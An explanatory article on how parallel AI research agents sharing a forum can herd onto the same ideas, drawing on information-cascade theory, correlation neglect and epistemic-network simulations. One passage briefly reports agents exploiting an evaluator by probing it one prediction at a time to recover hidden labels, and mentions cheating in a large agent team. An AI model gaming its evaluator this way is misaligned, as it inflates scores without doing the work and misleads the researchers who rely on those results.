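# Information cascades and idea convergence among parallel AI research agents that share a forum

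## How parallel research agents share findings, and how their ideas can converge

A research agent is a language model with tools. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next, often for hours or days without a person stepping in. Running a second copy takes only more computing time, so developers now often start several agents on the same problem at once. Many also give the agents a shared forum, which is any record that every agent in the team can read and write to, such as a message board, a results log or a code store.

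The forum lets agents use what others have learned, but agents that read the same posts may end up doing the same things. Social scientists have studied this pattern in people. *Herding* is any convergence that comes from observing what others chose. An *information cascade* is the special case in which each newcomer rationally follows earlier choices regardless of its own evidence, so new evidence stops entering the record. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether teams of AI agents behave this way, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

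### The set-up

In a typical arrangement, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude, each in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace with its own files. The agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded snapshots of their code for the others to download. To test a result, an agent sent its predictions to a remote evaluator, which returned a score. The correct answers stayed outside the sandboxes, and no manager told the agents which experiment to run next.

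Other systems share findings differently. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), the agents share one file system and keep a log that they can add to, plus a list of scores. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) stores every result, failure and untested hypothesis in Git, the version-control system that programmers use, and links each one to whatever it builds on. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), workers publish their conclusions only at the end of each research cycle, so each works alone during the cycle.

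Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that agents use these forums mainly to report what they tried and the score it reached. From the first hour, they tag the reports with short labels such as WIN and FAIL. This format is quick to scan but can leave out a good deal.

### One finding, from experiment to imitation

Suppose four agents, A to D, have to train an image classifier on data with some wrong labels. The evaluator returns accuracy on hidden test images. The starting program scores 71.0, but training involves random numbers, so rerunning it can move the score by about a point either way.

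Agent A tries filtering the training data by deleting the 30% of images whose labels look least plausible. One run scores 73.5. Agent A posts the method, the score, a link to the code and the tag WIN.

Meanwhile, Agent B has been working on self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. Its two runs scored 71.2 and 71.9, but it posted neither because neither seemed worth reporting. Before its third experiment, it reads the forum. It could continue with self-training, which may be improving slowly, or download A's code and adjust it. It downloads the code, raises the cut from 30% to 40%, scores 73.9 and posts a second WIN.

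Agent C now finds two high scores for filtering on the forum. The second carries some information because it comes from a fresh training run, but it exists only because of the first, and it doesn't show whether filtering is better than self-training. B has not posted its two scores for self-training. If C and D also choose filtering, all four agents will be working in one *direction* (a family of related methods), and self-training will end after two experiments without anyone having shown that it was worse.

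This story raises three questions about real teams. The most obvious is whether a shared forum crowds agents into a few directions. This outcome is usually called *idea convergence*, meaning a fall in the number of distinct directions a team pursues, whatever the cause.

*Flukes* are results whose scores are high or low mainly by chance. A's score of 73.5, for example, may be a point higher because of luck. Agents tend to announce their best runs, and readers tend to pick the best announcements, so both steps can favor lucky runs over sound ones. The team may then build on those lucky runs.

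*Exploits*, ways of getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, can spread between agents through a code store as easily as real methods. Wen and colleagues found one such exploit, in which agents recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Import AI (2026) reports on cheating in a much larger Google DeepMind team of 100 agents, which worked on 71 mathematics problems with a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful submissions.

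### What sharing is for

Isolating agents has drawbacks too. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) cut every channel between six agents that were tuning the training of a small language model. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group used roughly a third of its budget on duplicate work. The agents that got further took separate paths and ended up with incompatible programs, so nobody could combine their gains. This was a single run, and the size of the loss could easily differ in another, but it is clear how isolation caused it.

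Sharing also lets agents build on advances. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had an automated laboratory write 40 papers on ways of prompting a model to solve mathematics problems. The laboratory reached 78.2% accuracy with access to its own earlier papers, but stalled at 73.4% and 73.8% without them.

Park and colleagues traced, step by step, a run in which agents shared ideas for packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow, and the score barely moved for about half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the forum message, without reading the code, and fit a more thorough search within the time limit. A third added a bonus for touching the walls. The team's final score was 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous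 record. An agent working alone might well have dropped the idea after such a slow first version.

A forum does not reliably stop agents from duplicating work, though. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The second time, one agent had already posted a claim to the work, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note.

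### Three causes that look alike from outside

If every agent on a team is working in the same direction after a day, they could have arrived at it in at least three different ways.

**Common-cause similarity** is likeness that comes from the same model, prompt or training data and needs no communication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a clear example. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", a name that no experiment could have favoured over another. The first duplicated feature in *Stateless Language Agents* is another example, because both agents chose it before either could see the other's attempt.

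**Influence through the forum** means that an agent changes course because of something it read there. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the speed of the copying doesn't show whether it was sensible.

**Sound agreement** occurs when one direction really is better and the agents find that out. In the study by Gao and colleagues, five of six isolated agents discovered the same improvement, which was to halve the amount of text the model processes before each update. That change supplied about half of the total gain in a run of the full system, so the agents had good reason to agree. They were also copies of one model, which probably helps explain why they thought of it so early.

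Agents can converge both because they start out alike and because they influence one another, and even a detailed record may not be enough to separate these causes. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept nearly everything from a 104-hour run in which four identical agents trained a small language model. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. No agent wrote a note to its teammates until almost 16 hours in, which points to a common cause. But the agents could read one another's files, and did so 37 times before the first note.

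Much later the team tried two alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them. Those scores only weakly support the team's agreement, because each alternative got one round of experiments, and at least one began when the main line had already received 36 hours of work. No experiment compared two data sources with everything else held fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that a run without sharing would show how much the team adds to the result.

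### Why the test needs agents that cannot communicate

The missing run is an *independent baseline*, in which the same number of agents work with the same model, task and resources but don't communicate. Park and colleagues compare a team of *k* communicating agents with the best result among *k* independent ones. Using the best result matters because ten agents have ten chances of finding something good even if they never communicate.

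Wang and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with five independent runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average score is 5.4, but the better run in a pair scores 7.1 on average across all ten possible pairs. A communicating pair that scored 6.5 would therefore beat the typical single agent but lose to two agents working independently.

The same baseline helps separate the causes of convergence. Without the forum, the agents can't influence each other, but they still share a model and a prompt, and each can still learn from its own experiments. Any convergence beyond the baseline's therefore comes from the forum or from chance. Within the baseline, overlap in the first proposals, before any scores exist, reflects what the agents have in common from the start. If overlap grows as results come in, that is at least consistent with the agents agreeing because the evidence supports the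 same ideas. To judge whether the forum's influence was useful, researchers can compare the best results from each group, preferably on a fresh test that neither group could tune against.

Some invented outcomes for two groups of nine agents make the logic concrete:

| Directions without a forum | Directions with a forum | Best result on a fresh test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from the first hour | 2 from the first hour | About equal | Common-cause similarity |
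| 7 at first, 2 after a day | 2 after a day | About equal | Sound agreement, which each agent can reach alone |
| 7 throughout | 2 after a day | Team higher | The forum spread a real advance |
| 7 throughout | 2 after a day | Team lower | The forum drew agents away from better options |

A single pair of runs is weak evidence about whether sharing findings helps, because each team is only one sample. A fair comparison also requires both groups to do the same task. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while independent agents found 21. But the team with the forum used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within assigned code. Within that code, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability.

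### Measuring spread with Shannon entropy

Counting directions is a crude way to measure crowding. Nine agents split 3, 3 and 3 occupy three directions, and so do nine agents split 7, 1 and 1, though the second team is much closer to having a single idea. Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory, takes the shares into account. If a fraction *p*₁ of the agents works in the first direction, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the entropy is

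H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. It is zero when all agents work in one direction, and highest when they spread out evenly.

If nine agents work in nine different directions, each direction has 1/9 of the agents, and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six agents work on self-training, two on data filtering and one on something else, the shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. These contribute 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35 bits, for a total of about 1.22. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of directions, which is 9 for the first team and about 2.3 for the second. The second team is therefore about as spread out as one divided evenly among slightly more than two directions. Zhang and colleagues report the same conversion as an "effective cluster count".

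The entropy depends on the choice of categories, even when the agents' work stays the same. If the six self-training agents were using three distinct techniques, split 3, 2 and 1, counting those techniques separately raises the team's entropy from 1.22 bits to 2.20. Grouping the other three agents into one category instead lowers it from 1.22 to 0.92.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including "other". Zhang and colleagues used software to group written descriptions by similarity, with a default threshold of 0.90. They lowered it to 0.80 for their run because raw scores in the descriptions were keeping nearly identical experiments in separate groups. Entropy figures are comparable only if they come from the same sorting rule.

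Maximum entropy also depends on team size. Five agents cannot exceed 2.32 bits however varied their ideas, and the limit is lower for fewer agents. Entropy can therefore fall simply because some agents have finished, so Wen and colleagues dropped the late part of their runs, when fewer than five remained. Entropy at one moment also doesn't capture change over time. If all the agents try one direction together and then move to the next, the team scores zero at every step, even if it eventually tries every direction.

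Some agents will pick the same family by chance. If nine agents each picked one of eleven families at random, with equal odds, they would occupy only 6.3 families on average. A communicating team's entropy should therefore be compared with the entropy of its independent baseline, sorted by the same rule, rather than with the theoretical maximum of 3.17 bits.

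## Mathematical models of herding

Long before anyone ran teams of AI agents, economists worked out how sensible people can all end up copying the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the model that is easiest to calculate. Its agents adopt or reject a new behavior, but the model applies to any choice between two options, including data filtering or self-training in the four-agent example.

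### The sequential cascade model

One of the two directions is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. The agents choose once each, in a fixed order. Before choosing, each agent runs a small private experiment that points to the better direction with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half and the same for every agent. The experiments err independently. Each agent also sees the earlier agents' choices but not their experimental results. It then picks the direction more likely to be better given everything it knows, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

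Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that filtering is better divided by the probability that self-training is better. The odds start at 1. An experiment that favors filtering multiplies them by *p*/(1 − *p*), because that result is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if filtering is better as it is if self-training is better. An experiment that favors self-training divides them by the same number. With *p* = 0.7, the number is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

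Agent 1 has only its own experiment to go on, so it chooses the option the experiment favored. If it chooses filtering, anyone watching can infer that its experiment favored filtering.

If agent 2's experiment also favors filtering, agent 2 chooses it. If the experiment favors self-training, the two experiments cancel out, the odds return to 1, and agent 2 tosses a coin. Agent 2's choice of filtering is therefore weaker evidence than agent 1's, because it may have come from a coin toss. When filtering is better, agent 2 picks it with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. When self-training is better, agent 2 still picks filtering with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. Seeing agent 2 choose filtering multiplies the odds that filtering is better by only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31.

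Agent 3 sees two choices of filtering, which put the odds at 2.33 × 1.31 = 3.05. Suppose its own experiment favors self-training. That divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves 1.31, which is above 1. Agent 3 therefore chooses filtering whatever its experiment found, so it is in an information cascade. In general, the remaining odds are (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is above 1 whenever *p* is above one half, so the same cascade occurs at values of *p* other than 0.7.

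Agent 3 would have chosen filtering whichever private signal it received, so its choice gives agent 4 no information. Agent 4 is therefore in the same position as agent 3 and also chooses filtering regardless of its own signal, as does every later agent. If the first two choices had differed, they would have canceled out, and agent 3 would have been in agent 1's position.

### How often everyone ends up wrong

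Suppose filtering is the better direction. The first two agents both choose it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, which starts a correct cascade. They both choose self-training with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, which starts a wrong one. They split with the remaining probability of 0.21, and the next pair starts over with the same chances. The probability that no cascade has begun is about 0.044 after four agents and 0.0004 after ten.

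Nearly every sequence therefore ends in a cascade within a few steps, and the correct ones make up 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. The general formula is

P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

About 25% of sequences settle on the wrong answer, no matter how many agents follow. An agent relying only on its own experiment would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others lowers the error rate by about five percentage points.

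The agents would do far better to pool their experiments by working in isolation and then taking a majority vote. Three agents would be right 78.4% of the time, more often than an endless line of agents who see earlier agents' choices but not their experiments. Twenty-five would be right 98.3% of the time.

| Accuracy of one experiment | Right in the long run, seeing only choices | Majority of nine independent experiments |
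|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 73% |
| 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.9% |

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) report that agents who see only each other's choices get less than half of the improvement that full sharing of evidence would bring. When each experiment is noisy, they get almost none of it.

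The majority vote calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or architecture, so nine copies would probably do worse than the last column shows.

Small changes to the rules can have surprisingly large effects. Suppose agent 1's experiment is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%. Agent 2 now does better to copy agent 1 even when its own experiment disagrees, and so does every agent after it. The whole team is right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because the later agents' experiments no longer affect their choices. A public hint that is 71% accurate, released before anyone starts, has the same effect.

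If agents whose evidence is tied always trust their own experiment instead of tossing a coin, two matching choices imply two matching results, and the share of correct cascades rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. The 2021 review makes a similar point about people who overrate their own information. They may choose badly for themselves, but later agents learn more from what they do.

### Many options, and evidence of varying strength

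Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, which opens with an example about restaurants. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. It is common knowledge that A has a 51% chance of being better, but ninety-nine of the people have private tips in favor of B. The one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers this tip, which cancels out their own, so they fall back on the 51% and go to A as well. They would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as they were. All hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed their own tip, everybody after them would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers a "herd externality".

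The formal model in the same paper is closer to research, because agents choose from a continuous range of options and only one gives any reward. Some agents have a lead and others don't. A lead is either exactly right or worthless, and the agent who has it can't tell which. An agent without a lead copies someone who seems to have one. Once a second agent has followed the first lead, the next agent does best to follow it too, even if it has a different lead of its own.

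Suppose half of the agents have a lead and half of the leads are right. There is a one-in-four chance that the first agent with a lead has a wrong one and the next agent has none and copies it. Every later agent then copies them too, and nobody tries the right option. Twenty agents working separately would all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. This herding is a problem for a team of agents with an evaluator, because such a team needs only one member to find the right option. Banerjee notes that people who didn't yet know their place in the order might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

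A wrong cascade in the two-direction model lasts forever because no single experiment can shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.33. Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied a much more general version in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, and their 1996 draft states that wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals have bounded strength. Without a bound, some agent will eventually get a result strong enough to outweigh even very lopsided odds, and it will go against the herd. Later agents know that only very strong evidence could have made it do so, and they change course too.

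A bound on how far one experiment can shift the odds is less of a problem when it is high. If the bound is a factor of 19, agents start ignoring all their own results only once the record favors one direction by about 19 to 1, and the herd is then wrong at most 5% of the time. An agent that can run a large, well-controlled comparison is therefore valuable to a team even if most agents can't. Scores with normally distributed noise have no bound in principle, since an extreme result is always possible, but a team of nine may finish its work before one occurs.

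Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail without a herd forming. When agents have different preferences, their choices can become so hard to interpret that later agents learn nothing more from the record, and agents of each type keep splitting between two options indefinitely. A team in which some agents optimize for speed and others for accuracy might have this problem if the agents shared only their choices.

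### Why new public evidence breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even when many agents have joined it. After two agents choose filtering, the odds in its favor are 3.05, and they stay at 3.05 after a thousand more agents join, because those agents' choices add no information.

Suppose somebody now publishes a test that favors self-training and is right 60% of the time, less often than each agent's own experiment. The test divides the odds by 1.5, to 2.03. The next agent whose private experiment favors self-training divides them by another 2.33, to 0.87. Because the odds are now below 1, this agent chooses self-training, and agents' choices start adding private evidence to the record again.

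Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how occasional public releases of such evidence would affect a sequence of 1,000 agents with 75% accurate signals. With no releases, 81% of sequences end in the correct cascade. An average of one release raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The paper also describes the spread of a hybrid corn among 84 farmers in a New Mexico village. The corn yielded three times as much as their old seed, and the share of farmers growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. It fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

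For a team of research agents, this suggests that one fair comparison, posted where everyone reads it, can undo a long run of imitation, but only if the agents understand how little evidence the imitation provided.

### Seeing choices and seeing evidence

In these models, agents see what others chose and have to infer why. A forum can also show the scores, logs, code and predictions behind those choices. Economists call the case where everyone also sees earlier private signals the observable-signals regime, and classic cascades don't occur in it. An agent may still choose against the result of its own experiment, but later agents can still see that result.

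Suppose the first five experiments favor filtering, filtering, self-training, self-training and self-training, in that order. If agents see only each other's choices, and agent 2 and all later agents choose filtering, their choices don't reveal the last three results. If agents see the results, agent 3 still chooses filtering, by two results to one. Agent 4 sees a tie. Agent 5 sees self-training ahead by three results to two and chooses it. As more results arrive, the majority of them becomes almost certain to favor the better method.

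The 2021 review explains that cascades depend on choices being coarse, because later agents can recover an agent's private evidence if its visible action shifts a little with every change in that evidence. Even a partial report can help in this way. A forum post that gives a score, the number of runs and the spread between them works like such an action, while a post containing only "WIN" works like a choice between two options.

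A research team whose members post everything and read every post should therefore not fall into the kind of cascade described in the 1992 papers, but members of real teams don't post everything or read every post.

### How a forum can hide evidence

Wang and colleagues asked the agents in their experiments to post clear wins and clear failures but left posting entirely up to each agent, so agents had no clear reason to post a run that came out slightly ahead. Selective posting can make a direction look better just because more agents have tried it. Suppose two directions are equally good, and one run in six scores well enough that an agent bothers to post it. If agents have tried filtering eight times and self-training twice, the chance of at least one favorable post is 77% for filtering and 31% for self-training. A newcomer who sees only the posts will tend to join the direction that already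 had more agents, and will then add to its posts. The bias largely disappears if the forum also records how many runs each direction has had.

Posting has the same flaw as the choice in Banerjee's restaurant line, because the benefit goes to others. The agents that Zhou and colleagues recorded began writing notes to their teammates only after the operator told them that the final result would count the team's submission. Their documents had not mentioned this. The timing is consistent with the team result having prompted the notes, but one run can't establish the cause.

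How much evidence a forum preserves depends on its format. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a platform with both a leaderboard and discussion threads. The leaderboard keeps only the current best results, while the threads let agents post constructions that don't work yet and warn each other about numerical failures. An agent that read only the leaderboard would be in nearly the same position as agent 3, because it would know what won but not what else anyone tried. The Git record that Zhang and colleagues built also has views that show neglected branches and whether anyone has verified a result.

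Cascades can start even when every agent reports, if the reports are only summaries. In *The Agentic Scientist*, workers share conclusions but keep the logs and programs behind them in their own directories. A worker that reads "filtering works better" cannot tell whether the conclusion rests on one run or fifty, so it cannot weigh the conclusion against its own results. It can only defer to the conclusion or ignore it, which is roughly the choice that starts a cascade.

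A shared log helps agents only if they read it. Wang and colleagues told their agents that reading a full post uses more tokens than reading its title, and advised them to scan the titles and open only the posts that seemed worth reading. Teams of 64 and 100 agents produced thousands of posts, so the index listed only the newest 100 titles and any posts still unread.

Some agents clearly missed information on the forum. On a task to locate a source of groundwater pollution, agents announced the settings they meant to try so that others wouldn't repeat them. In the two runs where the researchers could check these claims against the evaluator's log, a third of the claims named settings that a teammate had tried minutes earlier. The forums also give some reason to doubt that agents simply follow the agent with the best score. On the pollution task and one other, the agent leading at the time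 received 17.5% of the agreements that named a teammate and the same share of the rejections.

### Counting one piece of evidence several times

Even if every agent posts its data and reads everyone else's, a team can go wrong by treating several posts built on one result as separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the standard name for this mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration.

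The sequential model illustrates the effect of correlation neglect. Suppose five agents in a row have chosen filtering. A reader who understands that agents 3 to 5 added no information puts the odds for filtering at 3.05 and is 75% confident. A reader who treats each choice as a separate experiment raises 2.33 to the fifth power, gets odds of 69 and is 98.6% confident. This second reader's confidence keeps growing with each new agent that makes the same choice, so one contrary result no longer makes any difference, and the cascade loses the fragility that would otherwise let the team recover.

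Posts on a research forum usually overlap only in part. Agent B's post about filtering came from a fresh training run, but any bug in A's code would still be there, and so would any quirk of the test data that happens to suit it. For errors that follow a bell curve and have correlation *ρ* with one another, *k* results are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on combining forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, four posts are worth 1.6 independent results, and no number of posts is worth more than two.

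Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this adjustment. Each question concerned a hidden fact with two possible values. Two sources gave three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated exactly how far the reports from one source depended on each other. The researchers could therefore compute the correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to it. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from a source should count as 1.70 independent reports, and both models gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. When the three reports were pure copies and should have counted as one, it counted them as about 2.9. Such copies alone justify 65% confidence, but Haiku's weighting would give 86%.

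Telling agents to count each source once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. It also made Opus's and Sol's answers worse in the independent case, where they had been almost exactly right without the instruction. On a forum, a rule like this would discard real replications along with copies.

The prompt told the strong models how the evidence overlapped, an advantage forum readers rarely have. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) left this information out of most conditions in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people, either once or as three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after a single report and 71% after three reprints. For phi4, another fairly small model, the share rose from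 21% to 90%. A note explaining that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three reprints, but none when it also saw the note.

In this experiment, Llama accepted none of the claims when all three reprints came from a single outlet, so much of the persuasive effect came from having different names on the reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, more than after identical ones. Agents on a forum produce this kind of record when each describes a teammate's result in its own words and under its own name. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions, which suggests that verbatim reposts may be less dangerous than paraphrases. However, these models were judging reports in a prompt, and agents that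 can rerun the code can check the result.

Model versions in a long project can share much of their ancestry. Of the 32 versions that Zhou and colleagues' team evaluated after hour 84, 28 included training by all four agents. Good scores for all 28 would be much weaker evidence for their common approach than good scores from 28 separate attempts.

### When running one's own test costs something

In the 1992 models, every agent receives a private signal without using any resources to get it. A research agent has to use computing time to run its own experiment, and according to the 2021 review, having to spend resources on private information encourages people to copy others.

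In the sequential model, suppose agent 2 has just seen agent 1 choose filtering. If agent 2 copies that choice without testing anything, it is right 70% of the time. If it runs its own experiment first, a result that favors filtering leaves its choice unchanged, and one that favors self-training leaves the evidence tied, so it chooses at random. It is still right 70% of the time overall. The result would have helped every later agent, but it doesn't improve agent 2's own accuracy, so agent 2 should skip the experiment if it takes any time or compute. Every later agent does the same, and the team's confidence rests on a single experiment with a 30% chance of being wrong.

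Agents can still benefit from running a more accurate test than agent 1's. A 90% accurate test would raise agent 2's chance of being right by 20 percentage points, which might justify a good deal of computing time.

The time needed to test a result varies widely between tasks. On a geophysics problem that Wang and colleagues used, the evaluator accepted at most one submission every 36 minutes and could take up to six hours to score it, in a 12-hour session. On a structural design problem, agents could check a design in about a second. All else equal, the pressure to copy an unverified result should be much stronger on the first problem. Language models also seem prone to copying when judging takes no time. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that the models followed visible popularity counts in a test with song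 recommendations.

An agent that copies a research direction and then works on it produces new evidence, but only about that direction. In the 1992 models, private experiments still provide evidence about both options after everyone has settled on one, so publishing the results is enough to correct a mistake. A research team that has abandoned self-training has no new results about it to publish. Bandit models, in which agents learn only about the options they try, were designed to capture this problem.

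## Simulations of scientific communities

Bandit models are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A few early losses can lead a gambler to abandon the best machine for good. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a bandit model from the economists Bala and Goyal to study how many results researchers should see from their colleagues.

### Zollman's model

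In each round, every researcher chooses between an old method and a new one. Everyone knows how well the old method works, so using it teaches nobody anything. The new method is either slightly better or slightly worse. Researchers use whichever method they think is probably better, and never test the other just to learn more about it. After each round, they update their beliefs about the new method based on their own results and those of their neighbors, the colleagues they are linked to.

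Zollman starts with four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. Only the last two test it. The treatment is better, but both testers get a slightly disappointing result, which has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their beliefs drop to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the treatment is probably better, so they stop testing it. Both testers get such a result 16% of the time when the treatment is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another test.

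The full simulations use the same rule with more data. The old method succeeds half the time, and the new one has a success rate of either 0.501 or 0.499. Each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. A batch with *s* successes and *f* failures multiplies the odds that the new method is better by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(*s* − *f*)

so 490 successes and 510 failures multiply them by 0.92. A researcher with several neighbors multiplies in one such factor for each batch of trials of the new method. The problem is very hard, because even when the new method is better, 46% of batches have fewer than 500 successes.

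Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, each researcher has two neighbors. The wheel adds one researcher linked to everyone, and in the complete network all researchers are linked to each other. Across 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle settled on the better method most often but was slowest, while the complete network did so least often but was fastest. Among all possible networks of six researchers, success rates ranged from about 80% to 90%, and the share of possible links that were present predicted success better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if they had lost a single link.

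Sparse networks do better because unlucky results influence fewer researchers. After disappointing results with the new method, four times as many researchers switched away from it in the complete network as in the most reliable sparse one. When only one researcher was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. These errors happen only when the new method is better, because researchers in every connected network eventually find out if the old one is.

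### Disagreement that lasts long enough

A second version of the model, from 2010, lets researchers be unsure about both methods. It represents a belief about a method's success rate as a beta distribution, a curve with parameters α and β. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the parameters become α + *s* and β + *f*, and the estimated success rate is α/(α + β). Researchers who start with large values of α and β are stubborn, because a few results barely change their estimates.

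Sparse networks were again more reliable. Stubbornness helped fully connected communities in much the same way, because researchers who saw everyone's results no longer gave up on a method too soon. But when stubborn researchers also had few neighbors, many communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Communities therefore benefit from *transient diversity*, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for good options to be tested and then gives way to agreement.

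Research on stomach ulcers shows how one misleading result can lead most of a field to drop a good idea. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. The idea recovered only in the 1980s, and its defenders won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

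*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly unrelated aids to group work, including sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits, help by maintaining transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether transient diversity is a decisive factor in how efficiently a community finds the truth. For a team of AI agents, the idea is at least a reason to track entropy over time.

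### A worked example with ten researchers

The risk of pooling results can be calculated directly in a simpler case. Suppose everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time, but nobody knows that the new one succeeds 60% of the time. Ten researchers start with a uniform prior (α = β = 1), which treats every success rate for the new method as equally likely. Each tries the new method ten times and drops it if the estimated success rate falls below 0.5.

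A researcher who works alone and gets *s* successes estimates the success rate at (*s* + 1)/12, which is below 0.5 if *s* is four or less. The chance of this is 16.6%. The chance that it happens to all ten researchers is less than 2 in 100 million, so at least one of them almost always continues with the better method.

If the ten pool their results, they all have the same estimate, (*s* + 1)/102. They drop the method together if the 100 trials produce 49 successes or fewer, which has a probability of 1.7%. Intermediate arrangements fall in between:

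| Who shares results | Chance that a given researcher drops the better method | Chance that all ten drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.6% | 0.000002% |
| Five pairs | 12.8% | 0.003% |
| Two groups of five | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| All ten | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Pooling is much better for each researcher but makes it much less likely that anyone keeps working on the method. A team that submits only its best result at the end should give more weight to the last column, provided a single remaining researcher can finish the work or persuade the others to return to it.

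The example stops after one round. If researchers continue in batches of ten, the chance that a lone researcher ever drops the better method rises to about 27%, while the pooled team's chance stays just under 2%. The example also assumes that separate groups never connect. In a cycle, good results spread slowly from neighbor to neighbor and can bring back researchers who gave up on the better method, so Zollman recommends few links, but enough to keep the network connected. Everyone in the example also follows the rule against testing what looks worse. If one member of the pooled team always tested the new method, the team's estimate would eventually rise back above 0.5 and the others would resume testing it.

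### Where the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reruns the 2007 model with many more settings. It calls the advantage of the cycle over the complete network the "Zollman effect" and finds it only where learning is hard. With six researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage shrinks to about two percentage points when the new method has a success rate of 0.51, and is effectively gone at 0.53.

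The binomial distribution explains most of this. When the new method's true success rate is 0.501, 46% of batches have fewer than 500 successes. At 0.51 the figure is 25%, and at 0.53 it is 3%. When misleading batches are this rare, a sparse network has few of them to keep from spreading.

Larger communities also benefit less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and the original 0.501, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100% of the time. The complete network settled in an average of 20 rounds and the cycle in 1,977, so the complete network could have repeated the inquiry almost a hundred times while the cycle did it once.

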